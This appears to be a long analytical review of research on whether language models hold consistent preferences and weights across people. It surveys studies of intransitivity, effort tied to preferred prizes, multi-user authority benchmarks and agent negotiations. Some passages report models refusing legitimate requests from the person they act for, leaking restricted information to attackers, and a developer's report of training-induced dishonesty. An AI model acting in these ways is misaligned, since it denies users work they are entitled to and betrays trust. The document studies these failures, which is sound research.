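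The order of the options affects models' answers. When GPT-4o had no strong preference between two outcomes, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome was listed first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that models use a fixed letter to express indifference. For example, GPT-4o always answered "A" when offered $3,000 or a car, but it chose consistently between the two when the sum was $10,000 or $1,000. Across many models, averaging over both orders made the utilities much better at predicting choices that were not used to fit them.

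The second piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because averaging cancels a position bias whatever its cause. Buchanan and Foster's test with identical portfolios supports the explanation better, because the models had nothing to prefer and most of them settled on one letter. But the car example also fits a preferential gap. Raising the $3,000 by a dollar would help distinguish such a gap from indifference, but raising it to $10,000 doesn't. Averaging turns both a gap and indifference into a 50–50 tie, which the fitted utilities then treat as indifference.

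Averaging choice shares across the two orders can also make a preference look weaker than it is. Suppose a model's score for Ana's report is 1 point higher than its score for Ben's data, and whichever option comes first gets 3 extra points. The model picks the report 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% of the time when it comes second, an average of 55%. Without the position bias, it would pick the report 73% of the time. Buchanan and Foster avoid this problem by averaging the score differences instead. Here the differences are 4 and −2, which average to the correct value of 1.

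Mazeika and colleagues also varied the prompts for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions from English into six other languages, added typos, changed the punctuation, rephrased the question, and replaced the labels "A" and "B" with others such as "Red" and "Blue". They also placed the questions after long software engineering logs. They refitted the utilities for each variation and found that they correlated highly with those from the other versions, while random utilities did not. Buchanan and Foster likewise report that using random tokens as labels made no meaningful difference to their results.

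These checks make it unlikely that the rankings come from one wording. They are less informative about exchange rates, because a correlation over a wide range of outcomes can be high even if close comparisons shift. Suppose the utilities have a standard deviation of 1 and two wordings give a correlation of 0.9, with independent errors in each. The difference between any two outcomes would then typically change by about 0.6 between wordings. In the example of Japanese and American lives, this would change a rate of 10 to roughly 19 or 5. Fitting a curve to the utilities for several numbers of people reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

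All the variants also keep the forced choice. A model that would normally decline to rank nationalities has to rank them in every language. Training may have shaped its refusal in ordinary conversation as much as its answers in the experiment, so neither is obviously its real view. For a shared assistant, the more useful format to test is the one that more closely resembles its work. An assistant with one free hour and requests from both Ana and Ben does have to choose, but it can ask them about their deadlines first.

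Mazeika and colleagues also fitted utilities to a model's answers after adding a line telling it that it was a particular politician. The utilities for a simulated Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those for a simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those for a simulated Donald Trump. So one sentence can replace most of a model's fitted utilities with others that also make sense, much as a prompt to play an evil persona changed Gemma's ranking of tasks. A utility function fitted without such a sentence describes the character that the model plays by default. Most users interact with that character, but an employer who gives the shared assistant a different role could get different exchange rates from the same trained model.

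## Stricter tests of whether one utility function fits

Utilities fitted to forced choices predicted 92% of GPT-4o's held-out answers and about 94% of those from seven newer models. A model can score this high and still be quite inconsistent, because most pairs of outcomes are easy to rank. Suppose a list of 500 outcomes falls into 100 groups of five, and a model ranks the groups consistently but has cyclic preferences within each group, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Of the 124,750 pairs, only 1,000 have both outcomes in the same group. Even if the fitted utilities got all of those pairs wrong, they would still predict more than 99% of the choices. Checking random sets of three outcomes for cycles would rarely reveal the problem either, since only about one set in 20,000 falls within a single group.

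The weight an assistant gives each principal matters mostly in close comparisons, such as two hours for Ana against three for Ben, and fitted utilities are most likely to get these comparisons wrong.

Averaging can hide inconsistency too. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as loyalty and sanctity. The models answered without reasoning first, and the researchers read the probability of each answer from the first token. Each model faced 12 sets of choices, one for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more likely answers were all consistent with one ranking of the principles. When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking.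 But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking from the averages matched none of the rankings from the model's individual sets.

### Improving an outcome step by step

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested close comparisons by improving one outcome a little at a time. Suppose Ana's report can have one of seven levels of quality. If the assistant would rather write her a mediocre report than clean Ben's data, it should also prefer writing her a good one to cleaning the data. If it doesn't, and it prefers the good report to the mediocre one, its preferences are circular.

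The researchers took 146 statements from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. They call each set of seven a ladder. People revised 35 ladders, and GPT-5.5 then checked whether the versions were in the right order and differed only in the intended respect. The researchers kept 100 ladders.

Each model compared all seven versions with the same 30 other statements, answering 20 times for each pair. The win rate is the share of those 20 answers that favour the ladder's version. Each ladder therefore gives 30 curves of seven win rates, for a total of 3,000 curves per model. The paper calls a curve strictly monotone if the win rate never falls from one version to the next better one. A single drop is enough for a curve to fail, for example if the fourth version beats a statement in 10 of 20 answers and the fifth in only 9.

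Six of the models ran both with and without reasoning, in which a model works through the question before answering. The last two columns give the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend:

| Model | Monotone, no reasoning | Monotone, reasoning | Upward trend, no reasoning | Upward trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
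| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Across all 16 configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves were monotone. But when the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time. GPT-5.4 Standard without reasoning did so 99% of the time, yet fewer than half of its curves were monotone, so its choices against other statements didn't reliably reflect which version was better.

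Larger models were not more consistent. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than GPT-5.4 Standard with and without reasoning, and the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning. This counts against the claim that coherence grows with capability, although the models differ in training as well as size. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, may make a model more consistent.

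### How much the strict score exaggerates

A curve has six steps and fails if it drops at any of them. If each step had a 92% chance of not dropping, independently of the others, only about 61% of curves would pass. An average near 60% is therefore compatible with models avoiding a drop on more than nine steps in ten. On the same assumption, GPT-5.4 Nano's score of 25.3% corresponds to about eight in ten.

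Noise could also cause failures. Suppose the true win rates at two neighbouring steps are 50% and 55%. With 20 independent answers for each, the better version would still do worse almost a third of the time. But Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which should make the models nearly always give their most probable answer, and report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1. So many of the drops are probably repeatable reactions to the wording of particular versions. The paper defines measures that would help settle this, such as a count of the drops too large to be due to chance, but its tables don't include them.

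The softer measures it does report are much more favourable. On average, the closest curve that never changes direction accounted for 93% of the variation in the original curve. This measure accepts steadily falling curves as well as rising ones, but 77% of curves also passed a test specifically for an upward trend. That test treats the 20 answers as independent, which makes trends look more certain than they are if a model simply repeats itself.

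Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a formula to 80% of the pairs and used it to predict the rest. About 92% of the time, the formula gave a higher probability to a case in which a model chose the ladder's version than to one in which it didn't. Shuffling the versions' positions on the ladder lowered the figure to 66%. So the models usually respond to improvements in the right direction, with local exceptions.

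These exceptions make exchange rates harder to measure. If the assistant prefers saving Ana two or four hours to cleaning Ben's data, but doesn't prefer saving her three, there is no single number of Ana's hours at which the two options tie.

Flat curves also count as monotone, which complicates the result for reasoning. A model that always chose Ben's data, however good Ana's report was, would pass. Claude Opus 4.6's curves were flat on average, which helps explain why it had both the highest monotone score and the smallest share of upward trends. Reasoning lowered the share of upward trends in all six models, so part of GPT-5.4's large gain may come from firmer choices for one side rather than closer tracking of quality. However, reasoning also improved held-out predictions in all six. The gain in monotone curves was small for Claude and Nemotron, and GLM-4.5 got worse, so the evidence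 that reasoning makes models more consistent comes mainly from one model family.

Only 9 of the 146 ladders clearly passed when GPT-5.5 checked whether each step changed only the intended property. Another 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive, and the researchers kept the inconclusive ones if they passed the other checks. Ajayi and colleagues also suggest that models are least consistent on topics where their training text contains real disagreement, such as religion and personal freedom, but there is only one ladder on religion and three on personal freedom.

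### What fixed scores and noise imply

A drop from 10 wins to 9 may be trivial, so a better test would compare a model's inconsistencies with those that noise around fixed scores can produce. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) does this with a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. For example, if the report beats the data 70% of the time and the data beats the slides 80% of the time, the report must beat the slides at least 80% of the time.

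The condition holds in any random utility model, as long as the noise added to the fixed scores is independent and has the same distribution for every option:

1. The chance that one option beats another depends only on the gap between their scores, and it never shrinks as the gap grows.
2. The report beats the data more than half the time, so its score is higher. By the same reasoning, the data's score is higher than the slides'.
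3. The gap between the report and the slides is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is larger than either.
4. The report must therefore beat the slides at least as often as it beats the data, and at least as often as the data beats the slides.

This works for any shape of noise, but the noise must have the same spread for every option. The Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own variance, so it can break the condition. Suppose the report's utility has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2, the data's has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the slides' has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The report then beats the data 60% of the time and the data beats the slides 98% of the time, but the report beats the slides only 77% of the time. A single ranking produces all three rates. A cycle, in which each of three options usually beats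 the next, is a more serious problem because no Thurstonian model can produce it.

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models compared pairs of items from sets of 50 on four tasks: which of two jokes is funnier, which city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, a large survey of human opinion on such dilemmas. The researchers presented every pair in four wordings and both orders.

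For each set of three items, the researchers measured how far the third win rate fell short of the required minimum, and averaged the shortfalls. Sampling noise alone produces some shortfall. To estimate how much, they simulated 1,000 sets of answers that fitted a single ranking, using each item's average win rate as a rough substitute for its unknown score. The real shortfalls were significantly larger than the simulated ones for nearly all combinations of model and task. The difference remained significant when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed, so averaging over different prompts can't be the whole explanation.

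At least one model produced true cycles. GPT-OSS 20B preferred that the car hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred hitting the old woman to hitting the athlete.

Statistical significance alone is a poor guide to the size of the excess over the simulations. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the excess was only 0.02 percentage points. On the Moral Machine, it ranged from 2.6 points for GPT-OSS to 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B.

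### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several consistent rankings and uses a different one from answer to answer. Suppose a third colleague, Cleo, joins Ana and Ben, and the assistant can give its last hour to any one of them. For each decision it draws one of three sets of weights with equal probability:

| Set of weights | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
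| First | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Each set ranks the colleagues consistently, but the majority preferences form a cycle, as they did with the three directors who voted on proposals. The assistant favours Ana over Ben, Ben over Cleo and Cleo over Ana, each two-thirds of the time.

To look for such rankings, the researchers fitted a mixture model. In it, a language model first draws ranking k with probability πₖ. It then chooses item i over item j with probability

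αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)

where θᵢₖ is item i's score in ranking k, σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model, and αₖ is the chance that the language model just tosses a coin.

They summarise the result as an effective number of rankings, which takes into account how evenly the model uses them. Two rankings used equally often count as 2, while a split of 90% to 10% counts as about 1.4. These are the results for the Moral Machine, next to the excess shortfalls:

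| Model | Effective number of rankings | Excess shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 7.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 8.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 3.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.3 |

Human answers gave 2.57, but more than one ranking is expected because the answers came from many people. The largest human component, with 59% of the weight, favors protecting children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favors protecting law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembles the largest component, with a correlation of 0.68.

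The researchers also repeatedly held back a fifth of the pairs, and the mixture usually predicted those results at least as well as a single ranking did. The gains were largest on the Moral Machine and half-lives.

### Limits of the mixture explanation

The two columns of the table don't match well. GPT-OSS has the smallest excess but the second-highest number of rankings. Gemma 4 31B has an excess of 3.3 points but only one ranking, so the mixture can't explain its violations.

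One possible reason is that some cycles are too strong for any mixture of consistent rankings to produce. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. If a model always draws from consistent rankings, the three win rates around the cycle can add up to at most 2, or an average of 67% each. The example with Cleo is at this limit. No mixture of consistent rankings could reproduce an assistant that favoured Ana over Ben, Ben over Cleo and Cleo over Ana 90% of the time each.

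Wasson and colleagues tested directly whether any mixture of rankings fitted their models' answers, and found one that did in only 13 of the 60 sets. None of Gemini's 12 sets passed, although the average of the 12 did. The researchers read the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from samples, so even a small departure may have made a set fail. A mixture can also predict better than a single ranking without being correct. Together, the two studies suggest that models' answers have more structure than one ranking plus noise would produce, but that a mixture of consistent rankings doesn't fully describe that structure.

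The components in Chawla and colleagues' study don't necessarily represent different values either. The researchers fitted the mixture to answers pooled over four wordings and both orders, so some rankings may reflect the prompts. They allowed at most five rankings, and in tests on simulated data their method was less reliable when there really were five. DeepSeek's figure of 4.89 mainly means that fitting its answers took nearly all the rankings allowed. OLMo reached 4.86 on city populations, where the question has a correct answer. DeepSeek used about three rankings on the same task. Two placed Denver third among the 50 cities, while the most common placed it 41st. The researchers call this structured confusion and distinguish it from disagreement about values, but fitting the mixture model isn't enough to separate the two.

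### Prices named on someone's behalf

The assistant's choices can also be inconsistent because it misjudges what Ana and Ben want. Suppose it is booking Ana a hotel room. It estimates that she would pay up to $300 for a room that costs $200, and up to $450 for another that costs $400. The first room would then leave her $100 better off and the second $50, so the second would have to cost $50 less for her to be indifferent. But suppose that when the assistant compares the rooms directly, it says she would be indifferent if the second cost $30 more. That answer favours the second room, while its separate estimates favour the first.

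In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues tested six models in this way on flights, apartments and hotels. They gave the models short descriptions of a person's preferences, such as wanting a low fare above all, and asked both kinds of question 15 times each. They then assigned each item the dollar value that best fitted all the average answers.

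The first three columns of figures show the typical remaining error as a percentage of the listed price. The fourth counts the pairs of offers, out of 48, on which the two kinds of question gave significantly different results. The last counts the pairs on which the results clearly favoured opposite offers.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Different results | Opposite choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
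| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 20 | 1 |

The inconsistencies are common, but for flights and apartments they are often too small to change a decision. The errors for hotels are much larger, partly because of the study's design. For each description of a person, the researchers fitted 19 values to 38 average answers about flights, but only 3 values to 23 answers about hotels, so the hotel model had much less flexibility to fit inconsistent answers. The hotel rooms also varied widely, from half a star to five stars and from $100 to $1,000 a night.

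Ford and colleagues also tested whether answers to direct questions matched the sum of answers to chains of smaller ones. If one offer is $40 better than a second and the second is $30 better than a third, the first should be $70 better than the third. The share of comparisons that failed this test ranged from 6% for Qwen to 69% for Claude. On four longer chains, GPT-OSS's error grew from 8% of the price with two steps to 36% with sixteen, so small inconsistencies can accumulate.

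The abstract concludes that a single utility function can't faithfully summarise such judgments. But the test also assumes that utility is an item's value minus its price, which makes every dollar matter equally. For a person on a tight budget, the last $100 of rent might matter much more than the first, so consistent answers on that person's behalf could fail the test. The result rules out fixed dollar values for the items, but not every utility function that takes money into account.

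The models were estimating what someone else would pay, not expressing their own values. The study is therefore especially relevant to a shared assistant, which has to estimate how much Ana and Ben would each gain before weighting those gains. If its estimate of Ana's gain depends on how the question is asked, its exchange rates will shift even if the weights stay the same. However, the study included no human comparison. People's statements about what they would pay also change with framing, so Ana might be no more consistent than the assistant when judging her own gain.

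### What this means for fixed weights

The four studies covered different models and counted against different claims:

| Study | Claim the results count against | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Ajayi and colleagues | Improving an outcome never makes a model choose it less often | GPT-5.4 family, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open models |
| Chawla and colleagues | Fixed scores plus equally spread noise explain the choices | Seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters |
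| Wasson and colleagues | One ranking, or a mixture of rankings, fits each set of choices | GPT-5.2, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama 4, without reasoning |
| Ford and colleagues | Each item has one dollar value for a given person | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and three open models |

Only the Moral Machine task directly compares the welfare of different people. Like the questions about lives in *Utility Engineering*, it can't show whether a model adds up their welfare.

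If a model draws on several rankings, its choices between two people can still look as if they came from fixed weights. Suppose the assistant picks one of three weightings at random, with equal chance, for each decision: Ana counts three times as much as Ben, the same, or a third as much. If it can save Ana two hours or Ben one, it chooses Ana under the first two weightings, and so two-thirds of the time. For any pair of options, it will choose the one that equal weights favour at least two-thirds of the time. If the manager recorded only the more frequent choice for each pair, equal weights would fit her log perfectly.

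A test of strong stochastic transitivity would detect the mixture. Two and a half hours for Ana always beat two hours for Ana, and two hours for Ana beat one for Ben two-thirds of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity therefore requires that two and a half hours for Ana always beat one for Ben. But the third weighting still favours Ben, so Ana's option wins only two-thirds of the time. The ladder test would miss this because the win rate stays level rather than falling.

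The weights that fit the assistant's more frequent choices may also differ from its average weights. Suppose it counts Ana three times as much as Ben in 60% of decisions and a third as much in the other 40%. Its more frequent choices fit a ratio of 3:1, but Ana's share of the total weight averages 55%, a ratio of about 1.2:1. With three colleagues, there may be no fixed weights that fit the more frequent choices. In the example with Cleo, those choices are circular even though each colleague has an average weight of 2.

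An assistant that drew a new weighting for each choice would waste some of its colleagues' hours, which it could avoid by averaging its weightings first and so having fixed weights. If it can save either two hours for Ana or one for Ben, an assistant that draws from three weightings saves 1⅔ hours on average, while one with equal weights always saves two. Chawla and colleagues' mixture assumes a new draw for every answer, but their data come from separate prompts and can't show how long a model keeps the same ranking. If a model keeps the same ranking for a whole conversation, it resembles the agents conjectured to pick a utility function at random at the start of each game.

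## Experiments on how models act when several parties' interests are at stake

A model that ranks outcomes consistently might still not act on that ranking when it does a task. For example, an assistant could choose Ana's report over Ben's data in every comparison, then do both jobs equally well. Some researchers have tested this by offering models prizes for good work, some of which the models rank higher than others. Other researchers have put models in situations where people want different things from them.

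### Prizes that a model ranks high or low

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman used the outcomes from their fitted rankings as prizes. Their seven models wrote essays, grant-proposal abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated passages from Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition and named something that a sponsor would fund if the model's entry won. The test had three steps:

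1. The researchers drew one prize from the top third of a model's own ranking and one from the bottom third. For DeepSeek V3.2, these might be saving 60 people in Kenya and saving one in Russia.
2. The model did the same task once for each prize, with prompts that were otherwise identical.
3. Three other models compared the two results in both orders without knowing the prizes, and voted for a winner or a tie.

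Of the 8,400 comparisons, 3,865 produced a winner. Zhou and Ackerman also ran the same kind of contest with other changes to the prompt:

| First version against second | Wins for the first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-ranked prize against lower-ranked prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to try hard against no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
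| Harmful prize against no prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The higher-ranked prize did no better than chance overall, and it had no reliable advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The instruction to try hard had a reliable advantage in 25 of the 28.

Equal quality across prizes would be weak evidence against utility maximisation on its own. If a model has no reason to save effort, maximising its fitted utility would mean doing its best for any prize it valued at all. But the models wrote below their best even for prizes they ranked highly. In the effort test, both prompts promised to fund care at a children's hospital, and one also stressed how important it was to do well, which improved the work considerably. Work written for prizes from the top third of a model's ranking won only 48.6% of comparisons against work from the hospital prompt without that added emphasis.

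Larger gaps in fitted utility between the two prizes made no reliable difference either. Letting the models reason first also made no reliable difference, although Zhou and Ackerman tried this only on essays.

The result doesn't exclude a small effect. The top of the interval is a win rate of 53.6%, which would mean about seven more wins than losses in every 100 decided comparisons, or roughly three more in every 100 pairs when ties are included. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the most advanced models, and they acknowledge that preferences might affect behaviour in settings they didn't try.

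The experiment is also limited because most of the low-ranked prizes were still good. In three of the four sets, every outcome saves somebody, so a model that responded only to bad outcomes would have shown no difference. However, the set of policy proposals includes some that models rank very low, such as a nationwide ban on abortion, and larger gaps in utility had no reliable effect there either. The harmful prizes did lower quality, even after the researchers removed refusals, which suggests that the models weren't simply ignoring the sponsor. But the researchers had chosen causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the drop may come from that training rather than from any general ranking.

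### Advice, refusals and games

A model's preference ranking predicts the advice it gives much better than the effort it makes. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested five unnamed frontier models. They had each model choose between pairs drawn from 72 entities and used the choices to rank the entities. In separate conversations, they asked each model which of two entities a user should donate to. The rankings based on this advice had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 with the original rankings.

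This is similar to the original question, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are easy to answer in the same way. The prompt also called the choice subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. Even so, nobody told them to do this, and a user asking for advice wouldn't know that the model had a favourite.

The researchers also asked the models how to divide $100,000 among 36 of the entities. The amounts correlated with the models' rankings at 0.80 to 0.91, but that doesn't establish that the models give each entity a fixed weight. If every dollar did the same amount of good wherever it went, a weighted sum would be highest when the top entity received all the money. Spreading the money makes sense if each entity's first dollars do the most good, or if the goal isn't only to maximize the total. The request to divide the money may also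 have encouraged the models to spread it.

For the donation questions, Slama and colleagues had used prompting techniques that discourage refusals. Without these techniques, all five models refused more often when the pair included entities they ranked low. For three of the models, refusals about entities in the top quarter of the model's ranking almost always described the choice as a personal one. Only 51% to 61% of refusals about entities in the bottom quarter did so, and these refusals more often cited a need for the model to stay neutral.

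The effect on the quality of work was much weaker. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the prompts said that correct answers would help a user win money for one of the entities. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one tended to be less accurate for them, and two showed no relationship. Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred entities. On longer tasks that involved web searches or computer security, the researchers found no effect, but they tested only ten entities per model and could have missed a small effect.

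They suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress their preferences when a task involves helping a user. They also suggest that the rankings may instead reflect associations learned from text, which shape what a model recommends without making it want anything. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, if the pattern extends to colleagues, a preference for Ana would affect whose requests the assistant takes first or turns down more than it would affect the quality of its work.

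Preferences elicited from a model can predict its choices badly, even when those choices directly determine who gets what. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted models' preferences from direct questions, then used them to predict the outcomes of games the models played. The preferences covered the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, the inequality between them and the effect on an environment. The comparison used only the last round of each game, so planning for later rounds couldn't explain any mismatch. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff. Errors about the partner's payoff varied in size and direction across games and models. If researchers use a model's answers to infer how much weight it gives another party, that weight may therefore be wrong when the model has to act.

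### Users with different authority

None of these experiments gave the model several people to work for. Yang and colleagues did, in a set of simulated workplaces with three kinds of task:

- Conflicting instructions. Between two and ten users with different levels of authority send requests. A chief executive might order a halt to a project while an engineer asks the model to continue it. The model must decide which requests to accept and, in a separate test, carry them out.
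- Access to restricted information. Only some users may see a file, such as a salary database, and others try to get it by pressure or by claiming permission they don't have.
- Meetings. The model must find a time that suits everyone who has to attend, sometimes by asking for details that people haven't volunteered.

The score for choosing requests penalises both kinds of mistake. If two requests are valid and the model accepts one of them plus one it should have refused, it scores 50%. These are the results for six of the 26 models, in percent:

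| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Serving authorised users | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.1 | 87.4 | 84.7 | 90.1 | 48.5 |

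The best models can follow a stated order of authority almost perfectly when they only have to say which requests they accept. A large, recent model can still fall short of this, as GPT-5.2 did. Even GPT-5.6 Sol satisfied only 86.8% of the requirements when users' requests conflicted, compared with 94.2% when they were compatible.

A perfect score for choosing requests wouldn't reveal any weights a model gives to users, because the prompt supplies their order of authority. It also wouldn't show that the model follows this order rather than using weights. Suppose ten users each make one request, every request counts as one unit, and the users' weights double from 1 to 512 as their authority rises. Each weight is larger than all the smaller ones combined, so the highest weighted sum always favours the person with the most authority. Telling the two rules apart would require varying how much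 is at stake, which the scenarios don't do.

### Titles, company and order of speaking

Yang and colleagues' additional tests provide more evidence about models' own tendencies. In one, they showed four models each user's job title next to a numerical level of authority, and gave the highest level to the most junior title. The prompt explained that authority came from owning the task, not from the title. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy in carrying out requests fell from 70.3% to 63.6%, while the accuracy of GPT-5.2, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-30B changed by less than one point. Claude may therefore have given some weight to seniority despite the prompt. The confidence interval for its drop runs from 0.9 to 12.5 points, so the effect could be very small.

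The presence of other people made a much bigger difference. In the access tests, GPT-5.2 gave authorised users the restricted information 60% of the time when other users were talking to it, and 99.5% of the time when they weren't. It also leaked information to attackers in 32% of cases when it was alone with them, but never when legitimate users were present. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, kept secrets better when the other users were absent. A fixed weight on an authorised user's welfare doesn't explain why she gets less help when someone else asks for the same file, unless helping her makes a leak to the other person more likely.

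Yang and colleagues marked who was speaking with a plain sentence, a name and colon, or machine-readable tags. In the access tests, the choice of format made little difference compared with the choice of model.

The order in which a prompt lists people can affect whether a model agrees to choose between them. In *Need or Reputation?* (2026), models chose between two people asking for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or a CV, one from the Global North and one from the Global South. Claude declined to choose in 3.3% of its 61,432 responses, usually on the grounds that choosing by nationality alone would be discrimination. It declined 5.7% of the time when the prompt listed the northern requester first, but only 1.0% of the time when the southern one came first. That objection applies equally in both orders, so it can't explain the difference. If a model declines more often in one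 order, a record of only its completed choices can misrepresent how often it favours each person.

Overall, the evidence suggests that models' behaviour depends on the situation rather than on one stable set of weights for the parties' interests. But part of the variation comes from mistakes about who said what or who may see a file. When Yang and colleagues reran the meeting-scheduling tests with one organiser speaking for everyone, and everyone's availability unchanged, the four models they tested found a valid time 15 to 32 percentage points more often. A model that loses track of one person's constraints may treat that person badly even if it would give everyone's interests equal weight.

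### Loyalty to one side of a negotiation

Some agents act for one person while talking to another with conflicting interests. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, give the example of a model selling a used car. The owner is asking $15,000 but would accept as little as $12,000, and she doesn't want the buyer to know her minimum or that she is keen to sell.

This agent would negotiate poorly for the owner if it gave her dollars and the buyer's equal weight. If the buyer would pay up to $14,000, changing the price between $12,000 and $14,000 only moves money from one side to the other, so the agent would be indifferent among these prices and could accept the lowest. To bargain well for the owner, it has to give her dollars more weight or follow a rule that has the same effect.

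Li and Shi's test covers six kinds of failure. The agent may reveal a secret, give in to pressure, hint that the owner is in a weak position, put any of these into a document, betray a third party's confidence, or refuse a harmless request from the owner, such as to summarise her own notes. Two models judged the conversations, and a program searched them for facts the agent should have withheld.

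Nine of the 13 models failed in fewer than 20% of cases on average. The other four failed much more often, with rates of 46% for GLM-4.6, 54% for GPT-5 mini, 71% for GPT-5 and 75% for Qwen3.5-27B. The last three mostly failed by refusing legitimate requests, which they did in 67% of their conversations, and they leaked secrets in only 3%. Failures among the nine better models were more evenly split, with 14% for refusals and 12% for leaks.

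A refusal to summarise the owner's notes leaves her worse off and helps nobody. No positive weights on the owner's and buyer's interests can justify it, so such failures don't show that a model gives the buyer too much weight. Some happen because the model confuses the two people. Li and Shi wrote a system prompt with seven rules, including one to treat the other side as a stranger the agent can't verify. With this prompt, the agent refused the principal's requests in nine of 12 situations chosen to test for this problem. The number fell to three when the researchers tagged each message to identify its reader.

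Anthropic reported that training in business skills and resistance to adversarial agents had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7. Removing that training for Opus 4.8 made the model more honest, but also easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Training an agent to serve its own side better can therefore change how it treats other parties.

The main limit of Li and Shi's test, for the question of weights, is that it never varies how much each side stands to gain. An agent that gives the buyer a tenth of the owner's weight could get the same score as one that gives the buyer none. Language models also played the other side, and skilled human negotiators may be harder to resist. The researchers didn't check whether the models that often refused are equally cautious with a single user. Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents that settle phone disputes for customers.

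### The priority orders that developers publish

Developers give models some guidance on how to handle these conflicts. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, assigns a level of authority to every policy and instruction. When two conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. Under the October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025), models should obey developers and users except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer answer. An edition from December 2025, listed in UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, has root, system, developer and user levels. Anthropic's constitution also ranks the company, operators and users, but not strictly.

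A strict priority order differs from a weighted sum, even one with very unequal weights. Suppose a developer wants replies of at most 200 words, and a user needs 210 words to avoid a serious mistake. The ten extra words lower the developer's utility by 0.001 and raise the user's by 0.5. If the developer's utility has a hundred times the weight of the user's, the longer reply loses 0.1 and gains 0.5, so the weighted sum ranks it higher. A strict order that puts the developer first ranks the shorter reply higher however much the user would gain, which is why it violates the continuity axiom.

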